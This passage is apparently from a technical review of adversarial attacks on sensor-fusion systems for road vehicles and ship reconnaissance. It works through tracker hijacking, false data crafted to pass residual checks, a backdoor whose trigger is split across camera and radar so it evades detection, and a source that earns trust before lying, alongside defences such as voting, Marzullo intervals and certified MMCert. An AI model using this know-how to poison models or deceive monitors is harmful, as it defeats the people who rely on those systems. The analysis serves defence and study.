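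If engineers keep the sensors' conclusions separate, a patch that deceives the camera can corrupt only the camera's conclusion. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that deceive both sensors at once. Their work also concerns road vehicles.

Cao and colleagues deceived camera and lidar detectors together by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects lidar, and earlier laser attacks on lidar had no proven effect on camera models. The researchers started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and calculated how small changes to its surface would alter both the camera image and the laser returns. An optimisation program adjusted the surface until the detectors missed the object. The result looked like a slightly worn or broken cone, which the researchers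 could 3D-print.

The tests used three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, against the fusion software in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The objects escaped detection more than 91% of the time. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm worked against another about 75% of the time. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

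In the physical tests, the researchers tested the lidar alone on a real vehicle, and it missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. They tested both sensors together in a miniature set-up, where the object went undetected at 85–90% of 20 positions.

Apollo and Autoware run separate networks for the two sensors and combine the results with hand-written rules. The attack still succeeded because both networks missed the object, so the rules had no correct result to choose. Processing each sensor separately limits the effect of an attack on one sensor but does not protect against an object that deceives every sensor.

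This attack would be harder to carry out against reconnaissance satellites. Apollo's camera and lidar are on the same vehicle and observe the cone at the same moment from nearly the same angle, and the attackers had full knowledge of the software. A camera satellite and a radar satellite may observe a ship hours apart and from different directions, and the adversary may never have seen their software.

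### The 2026 review, and the gap in satellite research

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2019 to 2025, of attacks on the perception systems of road vehicles. Only seven concern fusion, and in some of those the attack corrupts just one sensor. Sixteen propose defences based on fusion, but often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and none examines an attack that degrades a sensor slowly.

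The small number of fusion studies is weak evidence of how secure fusion is. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the difficulty of joint attacks, which require expensive equipment, precise timing and expertise in several fields. They also blame a common assumption that redundancy alone makes a system secure.

Their demonstration is weak evidence against that assumption. They pasted a pedestrian into a recorded photograph, added a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, and ran the PointPillars detector, which reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74. They emulated the effects of lasers and false lidar signals in software and give scores for one scene. Elsewhere in the review, they describe PointPillars as a lidar-only method. If it used only lidar here too, the altered photograph had no effect on the result.

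There is even less evidence for satellite imagery. *GeoThreat* (2026) lists research on attacks against optical models and against SAR models separately, and none of the experiments above used a model that fuses the two. Fusion models mix features the same way whatever the sensors are, so there is good reason to expect a similar weakness, but its size is unknown and may depend on the training data. A model trained mostly on cloudless scenes might rely more heavily on the optical image than one trained on cloudy scenes.

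### One overconfident source

When a system draws a separate conclusion from each source and then combines them, the outcome depends on how much weight each source gets. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an earlier attack on lidar alone defeated Apollo because Apollo gives its lidar results more weight. The risk of deception is greatest when a source's weight depends on its own confidence score.

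Suppose a ship is as likely to be present as absent before any report arrives. One sensor's report favours "ship present" by 20 to 1, which means that the report is 20 times as likely if there is a ship as if there is none. A second favours it by 10 to 1. An adversary has corrupted a third source, which reports 10,000 to 1 against. If the sources err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

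$$1 \times 20 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.02, \qquad p = \frac{0.02}{1.02} \approx 2\%.$$

The corrupted source has overruled two correct ones. A simple remedy is to limit every source to 20 to 1 in either direction:

$$1 \times 20 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{20} = 10, \qquad p = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

The corrupted report still has some effect, because without it the probability would be 99.5%.

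The limit causes errors when the strong source is right. Suppose the third source is a sharp camera image of an empty anchorage, and the other two reports come from a radar decoy and a false AIS message. The numbers are the same, so the limit raises the estimated probability of a ship from 2% to 91%, even though no ship is there. The limit also stops an excellent sensor from confirming a rare event by itself. If only one scene in 100 contains a ship, a correct report that favours a ship by 10,000 to 1 would normally raise the probability to 99%. Under the limit it reaches just 17%, and the operator has to wait for a second source.

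Engineers can choose the limit by estimating how often a source is corrupt. Let $\varepsilon$ be that probability, and assume that a corrupt source reports "no ship" whatever is there. An honest source reports "no ship" almost always when the water is empty, and once in 10,000 times when a ship is present. The true strength of a "no ship" report is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)/10{,}000+\varepsilon} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

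as long as $\varepsilon$ is much larger than 1 in 10,000. A 5% chance of corruption gives a limit of about 20 to 1. With a 0.1% chance, the limit would be about 900 to 1, and the probability of a ship in the example would be 18%. Signed images from a force's own satellite therefore deserve a higher limit than AIS messages. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ well for an adversary who chooses when to act, so the limit remains partly a matter of judgement.

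An adversary who corrupts two sources can get around the limit. If a fourth source also reports strongly against a ship, the odds become 200 to 400 and the probability falls to 33%. Sources that share a supplier, a navigation signal or a training set should therefore share one limit. Engineers can't apply such limits directly in a model that joins features, because the model doesn't calculate a separate ratio for each source.

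### Attacks on matching and tracking

Before software can combine two reports, it has to decide whether they concern the same object. Khan and colleagues describe a common rule for road vehicles, which matches a camera box with a lidar box if the two overlap enough. The usual measure is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For two identical boxes of length $L$, one shifted lengthwise by $s$, this is

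$$\frac{L-s}{L+s}.$$

With a threshold of one half, shifting a box by one third of its length breaks the match. An adversary who moved the camera's box for a 150-metre ship by just over 50 metres would leave the system with two unconfirmed objects instead of one confirmed ship, although both sensors had detected it. A looser rule prevents this but makes it easier to attach a report to the wrong ship.

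Tracking has the same weakness, and a tracking error can outlast the attack that caused it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2020 attack called tracker hijacking, which causes a long tracking failure by altering a few video frames. The attacker altered driving footage digitally and had full knowledge of the tracker.

A simple radar tracker shows how this can happen. It follows a tanker and measures each report's sideways distance from the tanker's course. Each minute, it predicts the tanker's position and accepts the nearest report within 250 metres of that prediction. It then moves its position estimate halfway from the prediction to the report, and adds three-tenths of the distance between them to its estimate of sideways speed, in metres per minute. For three minutes, an adversary replaces the tanker's true detection with a false one 200 metres from the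 prediction. In the fourth minute, the attack stops and the radar detects a fishing boat for the first time, 600 metres to the side of the tanker's course.

| Minute | Predicted position | Report accepted | New estimate | Sideways speed (metres a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 (false) | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 160 | 360 (false) | 260 | 120 |
| 3 | 380 | 580 (false) | 480 | 180 |
| 4 | 660 | 600 (fishing boat) | 630 | 162 |

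The tanker's real echo is back at 0 in the fourth minute, but the tracker rejects it because it is 660 metres from the prediction. If the fishing boat holds its course, the track settles on it over the next few minutes. The tanker's recorded history is now attached to the fishing boat, and the tanker gets a new track with no history. Both vessels are on the map in the right places, so a test that counts missed ships and false alarms would not detect the error. A speed check would also miss it, because 180 metres a minute is only about 6 knots.

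A narrower tolerance only slows the attack. With a limit of 150 metres and false reports 120 metres from the prediction, the prediction reaches 600 metres after four false reports instead of three. The narrower limit would also reject more true reports. Comparing other properties, such as length, works better. If the tracker stores an estimated length of 200 metres for the tanker, it can reject a report of a 20-metre boat. The adversary would then need a second ship of similar size.

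### A backdoor with its trigger in two halves

An adversary who can poison a fused model's training data could split a backdoor's trigger between two modalities, such as a painted mark for the camera and an arrangement of reflectors for the radar. The model would produce the adversary's chosen output only when both halves were present.

In the ship model, suppose $z$ now measures the evidence for "fishing vessel", a tanker without the trigger has $z = -4$, and poisoned training has made each half of the trigger add 3 to $z$. The model then assigns a tanker without the trigger a 1.8% probability of being a fishing vessel. One half of the trigger raises this to 27%, so "tanker" is still the most probable answer. Both halves together raise $z$ to +2 and the probability to 88%.

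Splitting a backdoor's trigger between camera and radar data would make it harder to find than an ordinary backdoor. A search that varies only the camera image and leaves the radar data ordinary could find at most half of the trigger, and that half's effect might be too small to raise an alarm. People are also less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. If each half appears independently in one scene in 1,000, both appear together in one scene in a million. A defender would have to search both inputs at the same time, which takes more computation.

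The split also makes the attack harder, because the adversary has to corrupt matched pairs of images, not just one collection, and a cloud that hides the painted mark disables the backdoor. The defender gains a possible test. If the fused model classifies a ship as a fishing vessel, but classifies it as a tanker when an operator withholds either the camera image or the radar image, combining the images has changed the result. The test requires a model that can work with one input missing, and it would also flag some untampered cases in which neither sensor alone provides enough information to identify the ship.

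There is little evidence on how practical such a backdoor would be against sensors. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and classed three as data poisoning, each of which attacks only a camera or only a lidar.

### Agreement in place, time and physical behaviour

A joint attack is difficult because the false signals must deceive each sensor and agree with one another. Khan and colleagues assume that an attacker targeting both camera and lidar roughly knows how the two sensors are positioned and can align the signals to within 10–50 milliseconds. They also list obstacles that their emulation left out: vehicle cameras have filters that block much infrared light, bright lasers can saturate a sensor instead of drawing a pattern, and dust and humidity weaken the beam.

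Attacks on even a single sensor were hard to carry out. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) found that attacks with transmitters or lasers usually required knowledge of the sensor's hardware, and their success depended on range, vehicle speed and the precision of the device. False radar echoes had to arrive between the end of a pulse and the first real echo, and worked only against slow vehicles. One method of blinding a camera worked only from 50 to 200 centimetres away. Equipment has since improved, but an adversary who combines such methods has to meet all their conditions at once.

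Cao and colleagues avoided the timing problem by using a single object, whose shape affects both sensors in ways that agree. Similarly, in reconnaissance, the camera image, echo and movement of a ship under a false name all agree because the ship is real.

Keeping the data consistent is much harder for a ship that doesn't exist. If the ship supposedly travels at 10 knots and two satellites pass three hours apart, its false image and radar echo have to appear 30 nautical miles further on at the second pass, with a continuous AIS track connecting the two positions. If the camera is sharp enough, the image should also show a wake.

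The way SAR displaces moving ships adds another condition. A ship moving towards or away from the radar at speed $v$ appears shifted along the satellite's flight path by about

$$\text{shift} = \frac{R}{V}\,v,$$

where $R$ is the distance to the satellite and $V$ is the satellite's speed. At 750 kilometres and 7.5 kilometres a second, a ship approaching at 3 metres a second appears 300 metres from its true position. An anchored decoy has no such shift. If it broadcasts an AIS message that claims the same motion, an echo exactly at the reported position is a sign of deception, provided that the position data is accurate enough. An adversary who knew the satellite's orbit could anchor the decoy 300 metres away to imitate the shift, but a radar passing in a different direction would expect the echo somewhere else.

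## Methods of combining sources when some may be false

False signals that agree across every sensor are hard to produce, so an adversary will often corrupt only some of a defender's sources. Whether this works depends largely on the rule the defender uses to combine the sources.

### Voting, and the choice between missed ships and decoys

Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each report "ship" or "no ship". If one "ship" report is enough to raise an alarm, an adversary must deceive all three sensors to hide a ship but only one to create a decoy. If all three must report "ship", the adversary can hide a ship by deceiving one sensor but must deceive all three to create a decoy. In general, when $N$ sources vote and the system needs $K$ votes for "ship", an adversary must corrupt $K$ sources to create a decoy and $N-K+1$ to hide a ship. These two numbers add up to $N+1$, so changing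 $K$ can make one aim harder only by making the other easier.

The rule also affects ordinary errors. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, use the standard formula for the chance that at least $K$ of $N$ sources report a ship that is really there:

$$Q_D = \sum_{i=K}^{N}\binom{N}{i}P_d^{\,i}\,(1-P_d)^{N-i}.$$

$P_d$ is the chance that one source detects the ship, and $P_f$ is the chance that one source reports a ship in empty water. Replacing $P_d$ with $P_f$ gives the false alarm rate. In the table below, $P_d$ is 90%, $P_f$ is 10%, and the sources err independently.

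| Votes needed | Corrupted sources needed to hide a ship | Corrupted sources needed to fake one | Real ships detected | False alarms in empty water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 1 | 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% |

The counts treat every source as equally hard to corrupt, which is seldom true. If AIS is one of three sources that must all agree, a crew can hide its ship by switching off the transponder, even when the camera and radar both detect the ship. Software should therefore treat silence as a missing vote, not as a vote for "no ship".

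A force can require different numbers of sources for different decisions. It could send a drone to look after a report from any one source, require two sources before a ship appears on the shared map, and require three before anyone treats it as a target. A cheap decoy that fools only one source would then waste a drone flight but would not appear on the map.

### Marzullo's intervals

A vote can settle whether a ship is present, but reports of its position almost never agree exactly. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, solved this problem for programs that control industrial processes. Each sensor reports a range wide enough to contain the true value if the sensor is working. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are false, at least $n-f$ ranges contain the true value, so software can rule out any point in fewer than $n-f$ of them. The combined range runs from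 the lowest to the highest remaining point.

Suppose five sensors place a ship in a channel at kilometres 10–14, 11–15, 12–16, 13–17 and 30–34. If one may be false, the software looks for the points that at least four ranges share, which are kilometres 13–14.

| False sensors allowed | Ranges that must overlap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None, so at least one sensor is false |
| 1 | 4 | 13–14 |
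| 2 | 3 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 2 | 11–16 |
| 4 | 1 | 10–34 |

The average of the five midpoints is 17.2, which lies outside all four ranges that agree. Marzullo's method also identifies the false sensor here, because a range that doesn't touch the answer cannot contain the true value.

The answer always contains the true value as long as no more than $f$ sensors are false, but it may be too wide to use. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, summarise Marzullo's limits on the width:

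- If $f$ is less than a third of $n$, the answer is no wider than the range of some correct sensor.
- If $f$ is at least a third but less than half, it is no wider than the range of some sensor, which may be a false one.
- If $f$ is half or more, it can be as wide as the adversary likes.

A system with five sensors can therefore tolerate one false sensor under the strictest limit and two under the looser one. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method and a later related method performed well when up to a third of the sensors were faulty.

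The results are reliable only if no more than $f$ sensors are false. If the software allows for two false sensors but three of the five collude and report 30–34, it returns 30–34 and flags the two honest sensors as faulty.

### Why the most precise sensor needs the most protection

A false report of 30–34 is easily detected, and the software discards it. Ivanov and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the method and avoids detection by making each false range touch the software's answer. This adversary can't push the true value out of the answer but can make the answer wider.

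How much an adversary can widen the answer depends on which sensor it controls. Suppose two sensors have ranges 1 kilometre wide, a third has a range 10 kilometres wide, and the software allows for one false sensor. The ship is at kilometre 20. If all three are honest, or if the adversary controls the wide one, the answer is never more than 2 kilometres wide, because every point in it must lie in at least one honest narrow range. But if the adversary controls a narrow one, the reports could be 20–21 (honest), 20–30 (honest) and 29–30 (false). The answer is then 20–30, and all three ranges touch it. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, in general, corrupting the least precise sensors never makes the worst case worse, while corrupting the most precise ones can make the answer as wide as possible. They advise designers to protect the most precise sensors first. In ship tracking that usually means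 AIS, which is also the easiest source to falsify.

In this example, the points that two sensors share lie only in 20–21 and 29–30. Marzullo joins such stretches because a control program needs a single range. Someone searching for a ship would do better to keep them separate, since checking two one-kilometre stretches takes less effort than checking all ten kilometres.

An adversary does more damage if it can read the other reports before sending its own. Ivanov and colleagues compared two orders of reporting, one starting with the most precise sensor and the other with the least precise. With three sensors whose ranges were 5, 11 and 17 units wide, one of them corrupted, the answer averaged 10.8 units wide in the first order and 13.6 in the second. Starting with the most precise sensor was never worse on average in any system they tried, but they did not prove that this always holds. An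 intruder inside a military network might be able to read the other reports first, but the crew of a ship broadcasting a false position usually couldn't.

Reconnaissance sources also report at different times. Marzullo therefore widens each range to allow for the fastest possible change. If a ship could be travelling at 15 knots, a radar position two hours old needs another 30 nautical miles at each end, so it can rule out little. The time it takes to collect reports also affects $f$. An adversary might deceive a drone's navigation in the morning and a radar satellite in the evening, corrupting only one source at a time, but software that combines the two reports has to count both as false.

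### Networks in which some members lie

Marzullo's limits cover the worst case for a few sensors. A separate body of theory deals with large networks of cheap sensors that each send a single yes or no to a central computer, the fusion centre. Researchers call the lying sensors Byzantine, after a puzzle about treacherous generals, and ask what share of them would leave the fusion centre no better off than if it had received no reports.

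Kailkhura and colleagues assume that each liar observes the scene as well as an honest sensor does and then reports the opposite. If the share of liars is $\alpha$, the chance that a randomly chosen report says "ship" is

$$(1-\alpha)P_d+\alpha(1-P_d)\ \text{ with a ship present},\qquad (1-\alpha)P_f+\alpha(1-P_f)\ \text{ without one}.$$

The difference between the two is $(1-2\alpha)(P_d-P_f)$, which is zero when $\alpha$ is one half. "Ship" reports are then equally common whether or not a ship is there, so no fusion rule can extract information from them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds that a large enough network can still reach reliable decisions when $\alpha$ is below one half.

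That limit is too generous for reconnaissance. Marano, Matta and Tong earlier studied attackers who know the truth, an assumption that Kailkhura and colleagues consider unrealistic but useful as a bound. An adversary hiding its own ship does know the truth, so a sensing error never causes the sensors it controls to report the ship by accident. The table shows how many of 100 sensors would report a ship on average, with $P_d$ at 90% and $P_f$ at 10%.

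| Share of liars | Liars reverse their own reading: ship present / absent | Liars know the truth: ship present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| 20% | 74 / 26 | 72 / 28 |
| 40% | 58 / 42 | 54 / 46 |

Setting the two chances equal for liars who know the truth gives

$$\alpha = \frac{P_d-P_f}{1+P_d-P_f},$$

or 44% here. With poor sensors that detect 60% of ships and raise false alarms 40% of the time, it is only 17%. The poorer the honest sensors, the fewer liars it takes to drown them out.

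A small network can also perform poorly when it is far below the limit. Suppose the system reports a ship when at least two of three sensors do, and an attacker who knows the truth makes one sensor always report the opposite. Both honest sensors then have to detect a ship before the system reports it. Detection falls from 97.2% to 81%, and false alarms rise from 2.8% to 19%.

Reversing every report isn't necessarily an adversary's best choice. Suppose an adversary controls a sensor with the error rates above, doesn't know how many votes the fusion centre requires, and wants the sensor's reports to be wrong as often as possible. Under the formulas of Kailkhura and colleagues, the sensor should report "ship" every time if fewer than one scene in ten contains a ship. When ships appear in 5% of scenes, even an honest "ship" report is right only 32% of the time, so passing it on is wrong more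 often than reversing it. However, a fusion centre would soon notice a sensor that reports a ship in every scene, and an adversary trying to hide one particular ship would have the sensor report "no ship" instead.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) found that compromised sensors sometimes do more harm by making their reports as uninformative as possible than by always giving wrong ones. A fusion centre that adapts can invert the reports of a sensor identified as always wrong, but it gets no information from one that answers at random.

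In many military networks, stations relay reports from the stations below them. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (2013) shows that such a network also fails once a certain share of individual decisions is false. A corrupted station near the top might falsify every report it relays, so an adversary could reach that share by corrupting far fewer stations than in a network where each sensor reports directly.

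### False data that passes the residual test

Tracking software estimates an object's state, meaning quantities such as a ship's position and speed. It usually has more reports than unknowns, so it can check the reports against one another. It finds the state that best fits all the reports, calculates what each sensor should have reported if that state were true, and measures the difference from the actual report, called the residual. A large residual means that something is wrong with the reports.

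In symbols, the reports $z$ depend on the state $x$ through a known table of numbers $H$, plus ordinary errors $e$:

$$z = Hx + e,\qquad \hat x = (H^{\mathsf T}H)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}z,\qquad \text{alarm if } \lVert z-H\hat x\rVert > \tau.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the best-fitting state and $\tau$ is the threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009, in work on electric power grids, how false data can pass this test. The adversary chooses the error $c$ that it wants in the estimate and adds exactly what each sensor would have reported if the state had really changed by $c$. The false part therefore has the form $Hc$. The estimate moves to $\hat x + c$, and the residual becomes

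$$z+Hc-H(\hat x+c) = z-H\hat x,$$

the same as before the attack. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing for the test to measure.

A tanker moving along a channel shows how this works. Its AIS messages give its position at 02:00 and 03:00, and a coastal radar measures its speed. The state consists of its position at 02:00 and its speed, and the true values are kilometre 40 and 20 kilometres an hour. Ignoring ordinary errors:

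| Attack | First position, second position, speed | Best-fitting state | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 60, 20 | Kilometre 40 at 20 km/h | 0 |
| Add 5 to the second position | 40, 65, 20 | Kilometre 41.7 at 21.7 km/h | 2.9 |
| Add 5 to both positions | 45, 65, 20 | Kilometre 45 at 20 km/h | 0 |

The second attack on the list fails because no ship at a constant speed could have produced those three reports. The last one succeeds because a ship five kilometres further on would have produced exactly those numbers, and the crew can carry it out with the transponder alone. The radar's speed reading is accurate, but it can't reveal the false position because a ship's speed doesn't indicate where it is.

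The adversary needs to know $H$. In a power grid this means knowing the wiring, which the operator may keep secret. In tracking, much of $H$ is geometry and timing, which an outsider can often work out. A better defence than secrecy is to have enough sources that the adversary cannot alter to determine the whole state by themselves. If a second radar measured the tanker's position and the adversary could alter neither radar, any false AIS position would leave a residual. Small shifts could still go undetected, because their residuals would be no larger than those from ordinary errors.

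### How many sources it takes to recover the truth

A residual can show that some report is false without showing which one. Suppose the three reports in the tanker example come from separate sources, one of which has been corrupted, and give a starting position of kilometre 40, a second position of kilometre 65 and a speed of 20. The reports would agree if the ship had started at kilometre 45, if its second position were kilometre 60, or if its speed were 25, so any of the three could be the false one.

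With up to $q$ corrupted sources, the general condition for recovering the state is that it must remain observable after the defender removes any $2q$ sources, meaning that the remaining reports are enough to determine it. The factor of 2 comes from comparing two candidate states, each of which fits the reports from all but at most $q$ sources. At most $2q$ sources fail to fit one candidate or the other, and the rest fit both. If the rest are enough to determine the state, the two candidates must be the same.

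If one of three sources is false, removing two leaves a single report, which cannot determine both position and speed. A fourth source that gives the ship's position at 04:00 fixes this, because any two of the four reports determine the state. If the fourth source correctly reports kilometre 80, the only possible explanation is that the ship was at kilometre 40, moving at 20 kilometres an hour, and the second position report was false. Detecting a false report is easier than correcting it, because the state only has to remain observable after the removal of any $q$ sources. Three sources were therefore enough to show that one report was false.

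To check for false data, engineers have to count sources rather than reports. Suppose there are three reports, two of position and one of speed, and one transponder supplies both positions. Removing that transponder leaves only the speed, so the three reports cannot even show that its positions are false.

When every sensor measures the same single quantity, the condition reduces to $N-2q\ge 1$, which means the number of sensors must be at least one more than twice the number of false ones. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives a method for this case. It checks every group of $N-q$ sensors, measures how far each reading lies from the group's average, and returns the average of the group whose largest difference is smallest. The midpoints of the five ranges used earlier are 12, 13, 14, 15 and 32. With $q=1$, the group without the 32 has an average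 of 13.5 and a largest difference of 1.5. Every group that includes the 32 has a largest difference of more than 13, so the method returns 13.5.

A false report close to the honest ones can still shift the answer slightly. If the false sensor reports 16 instead of 32, the group 13, 14, 15 and 16 agrees just as well as the honest four, and the answer could move to 14.5. The condition therefore guarantees exact recovery only when honest reports contain no error. Otherwise, it keeps the damage comparable to the honest sensors' own errors.

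Trying every group becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. There are 1,140 ways to leave out three sensors from 20, but about 17 trillion ways to leave out ten from 100. Marzullo's method avoids this by sorting the ends of the ranges, which is quick even for thousands of sensors, but it handles only one quantity at a time.

### Trust that an adversary earns

None of the methods so far uses a source's history. An obvious improvement is to give more weight to sources that have been right before. A simple estimate of reliability after $a$ correct reports and $b$ false ones is

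$$t = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2},$$

which starts at one half for a new source. If sources err independently, the best weight for a yes-or-no vote is $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right half the time gets zero.

Weighting sources by their estimated reliability works well against poor sensors, but an adversary can exploit it by reporting truthfully until a lie is worth damaging that estimate. Suppose a source controlled by the adversary sends 98 correct reports about ships that don't matter. Its estimated reliability is then 99% and its weight is 4.6. Two honest sources with 90% reliability have a combined weight of 4.4, so if the 99th report is a lie, the adversary's source outvotes both of them.

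If the defender later discovers the lie, the source's weight falls only to 3.9. After another 64 correct reports, it could outvote the same two sources again. A shipping company that carries ordinary cargo most of the year would send those reports anyway.

A defender can make old reports count for less. If each report loses a tenth of its influence every time a new one arrives, even a source with a perfect record gets an estimated reliability of about 92% and a weight of 2.4. This limits the weight of any single source, so the lying source cannot outvote two good ones. But it also discards evidence about excellent sensors and lets a source that has been caught lying recover its standing sooner.

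Screening for suspicious sources has a similar weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes isolating any sensor whose reports depart from the statistics expected of an honest one. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* notes that a malicious sensor can avoid this by lying only some of the time, and can coordinate with others. A sensor that is normally wrong 10% of the time should make about ten errors in 100 reports, give or take three. Five deliberate lies would raise the count to 14 or 15, which an honest sensor could also reach by chance.

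A source's record may also be unreliable, because often the only way to judge its past reports is to compare them with what other sources reported. If the adversary controls most of the sources for one port, those sources will confirm each other and gain weight, while an honest source loses it. A defender should therefore score sources only against checks that don't depend on them, such as an inspection of the ship in harbour. The defender should also keep separate scores for different subjects, because many accurate reports on fishing boats are little evidence that a source will report a weapons shipment accurately.

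### Certified defences for models that combine modalities

The methods above need separate reports to compare, but a model that fuses features from several sensors gives a single answer, so a defender has to protect the model as a whole. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMCert* as the first certified defence for such models, meaning one with a mathematical guarantee.

MMCert randomly selects a small number of elements from each modality, such as pixels from a camera image and from a depth image, and runs the model on only those. It repeats this 100 times with different random selections and takes the most common answer. An adversary who has altered a few pixels can't affect the answers from selections that don't include those pixels.

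If modality $i$ has $n_i$ elements, the adversary changes $r_i$ of them, and each selection contains $k_i$, the share of selections that miss every change is

$$\rho = \prod_i \frac{\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}.$$

At worst, all the other selections switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the leading answer is safe if its lead is at least $2(1-\rho)$, apart from a tiny rounding term. The lead is estimated from 100 runs, so the guarantee has a chance of error, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.1%.

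The method was tested on recordings of people expressing emotions, each with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Every selection contained five video frames and 1,000 audio frames. Certified accuracy is the share of test recordings for which the model's answer is correct and no attack of the stated size could change it. It was above 40% for attacks that altered eight frames in each modality. An older method, which draws its selections from both modalities pooled, had a certified accuracy of zero for attacks of that size.

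Certified accuracy fell abruptly to zero when the adversary could alter ten frames in each modality. With eight altered frames in each, about 61% of selections miss them all, so the leading answer needs a lead of 78 percentage points. With ten, the required lead is 93 points, and 100 runs are too few to establish it with the required confidence even if every run gives the same answer. Certified accuracy stayed above 40% when the adversary could only insert ten frames into each modality, and above 60% when it could only delete ten.

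A second test, on finding the road in paired camera and depth images, is closer to reconnaissance. Each image had 465,750 pixels, and each selection contained 9,000 from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image. The guarantee at those settings cannot cover more than 31 altered pixels in each image, because by the formula above, 32 or more would put an altered pixel in at least half of the selections. A square patch six pixels wide exceeds that limit, with 36 pixels. A 200-metre tanker in a radar image with ten-metre pixels covers about 60, so a decoy of that size would fall outside the guarantee.

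A larger patch might still fail, but the mathematics no longer rules out its success. Certified methods are attractive because, as Wang and colleagues note, stronger attacks have broken most defences that were tested only by experiment. But MMCert's guarantee covers only altered inputs, so it does not protect against a physical decoy that the sensors record accurately.

Wang and colleagues also found that when an adversary can alter more of one modality than the other, it helps to select fewer elements from the more exposed one, as long as the model still works well on ordinary inputs. For a model that fuses satellite images with AIS, that would mean relying less on AIS if the images alone can identify most ships.

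## Tests of cross-checking, and the part played by human review

A mathematical guarantee holds only while enough sources are uncompromised, and it can't show whether real sensors agree closely enough for one to check another. Walter and colleagues, at the University of Plymouth in England, tested this on an uncrewed boat. They built a cross-check from three sensors, attacked it, and compared its confidence in false contacts with that of the same detection models alone.

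### The Plymouth trials

The boat, named Bauza, carries a camera, a radar and an AIS receiver. Between 2022 and 2024 the team recorded several days of data on a test range near Plymouth and labelled it by hand. Software combined the camera view, the radar screen and the AIS display into a single picture. Three detection models, one per sensor, searched it for vessels.

This layout affects the results because the radar and AIS models read pictures of a screen. An attacker who alters the picture can create an AIS contact without sending an AIS message. A system that decoded the messages directly would not have this weakness.

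Each contact then goes through three checks. The first is whether the other sensors that should detect the vessel do detect it. The second compares positions. To compare a radar contact with a camera image, the software multiplies the contact's position by a 3×3 matrix, called a homography, that converts points on the flat chart into points in the picture. The third uses a simple classifier to check whether the length and width in the AIS message are plausible for the size of the echo.

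The position check has to allow for large errors in distance. From a camera five metres above the water, the line of sight to a ship a kilometre away dips by only 0.005 radians. If a wave tilts the boat by 0.001 radians, about 0.06 degrees, the calculated distance becomes 833 or 1,250 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Walter and colleagues therefore treat each converted position as the centre of a bell-shaped spread of probable positions.

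The checks change the model's confidence by fixed amounts:

$$C_{\text{final}} = \min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\big(0,\ C_0 + \textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k\big)\Big).$$

$C_0$ is the model's own confidence, $s_k$ is +1 if the contact passes check $k$ and −1 if it fails, and $\delta_k$ is an amount the developer chooses. The study gives 0.3 as an example. The table applies the formula with $\delta_k = 0.3$ for every check and $C_0 = 0.7$.

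| Contact | Another sensor detects it | Positions agree | Sizes agree | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tanker, broadcasting truthfully | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| False AIS message with nothing at the position | No | No | No | 0 |
| Buoy with a false tanker message | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |
| Real warship with a very weak radar echo and no AIS, seen by camera | No | No | No | 0 |

The buoy gets full marks because two passes outweigh one failure. A second version of the study's calculation caps the score at 1 after each check, which gives the buoy 0.7. The checks don't lower the decoy's overall score in either version. Walter and colleagues let developers penalise some failures more than others, and anyone who copies the method should set the penalty for a size mismatch much higher than 0.3.

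The warship is a harder problem. The study mentions stealth ships as one reason a radar echo might be missing. Dismissing whatever a second sensor can't confirm suits a small boat trying not to swerve for objects that aren't there, but it would be a poor rule for a navy searching for that warship.

The score is also not a probability, because the formula does not ensure that nine in ten contacts scoring 0.9 are real. The software shows the score to a remote operator and does not block low-scoring contacts.

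### What "up to" conceals

The study's main claims are that loss falls by up to 35% for pixel attacks on several sensors, and by up to 100% for both patches and spoofing. Loss measures the gap between the score and the truth. Every contact in the attack tests is false and should score zero, so the average absolute error is the average confidence that remains in contacts that don't exist.

| Attack | Squared error, models alone | Squared error, with cross-checks | Reduction | Confidence left in false contacts |
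|---|---|---|---|---|
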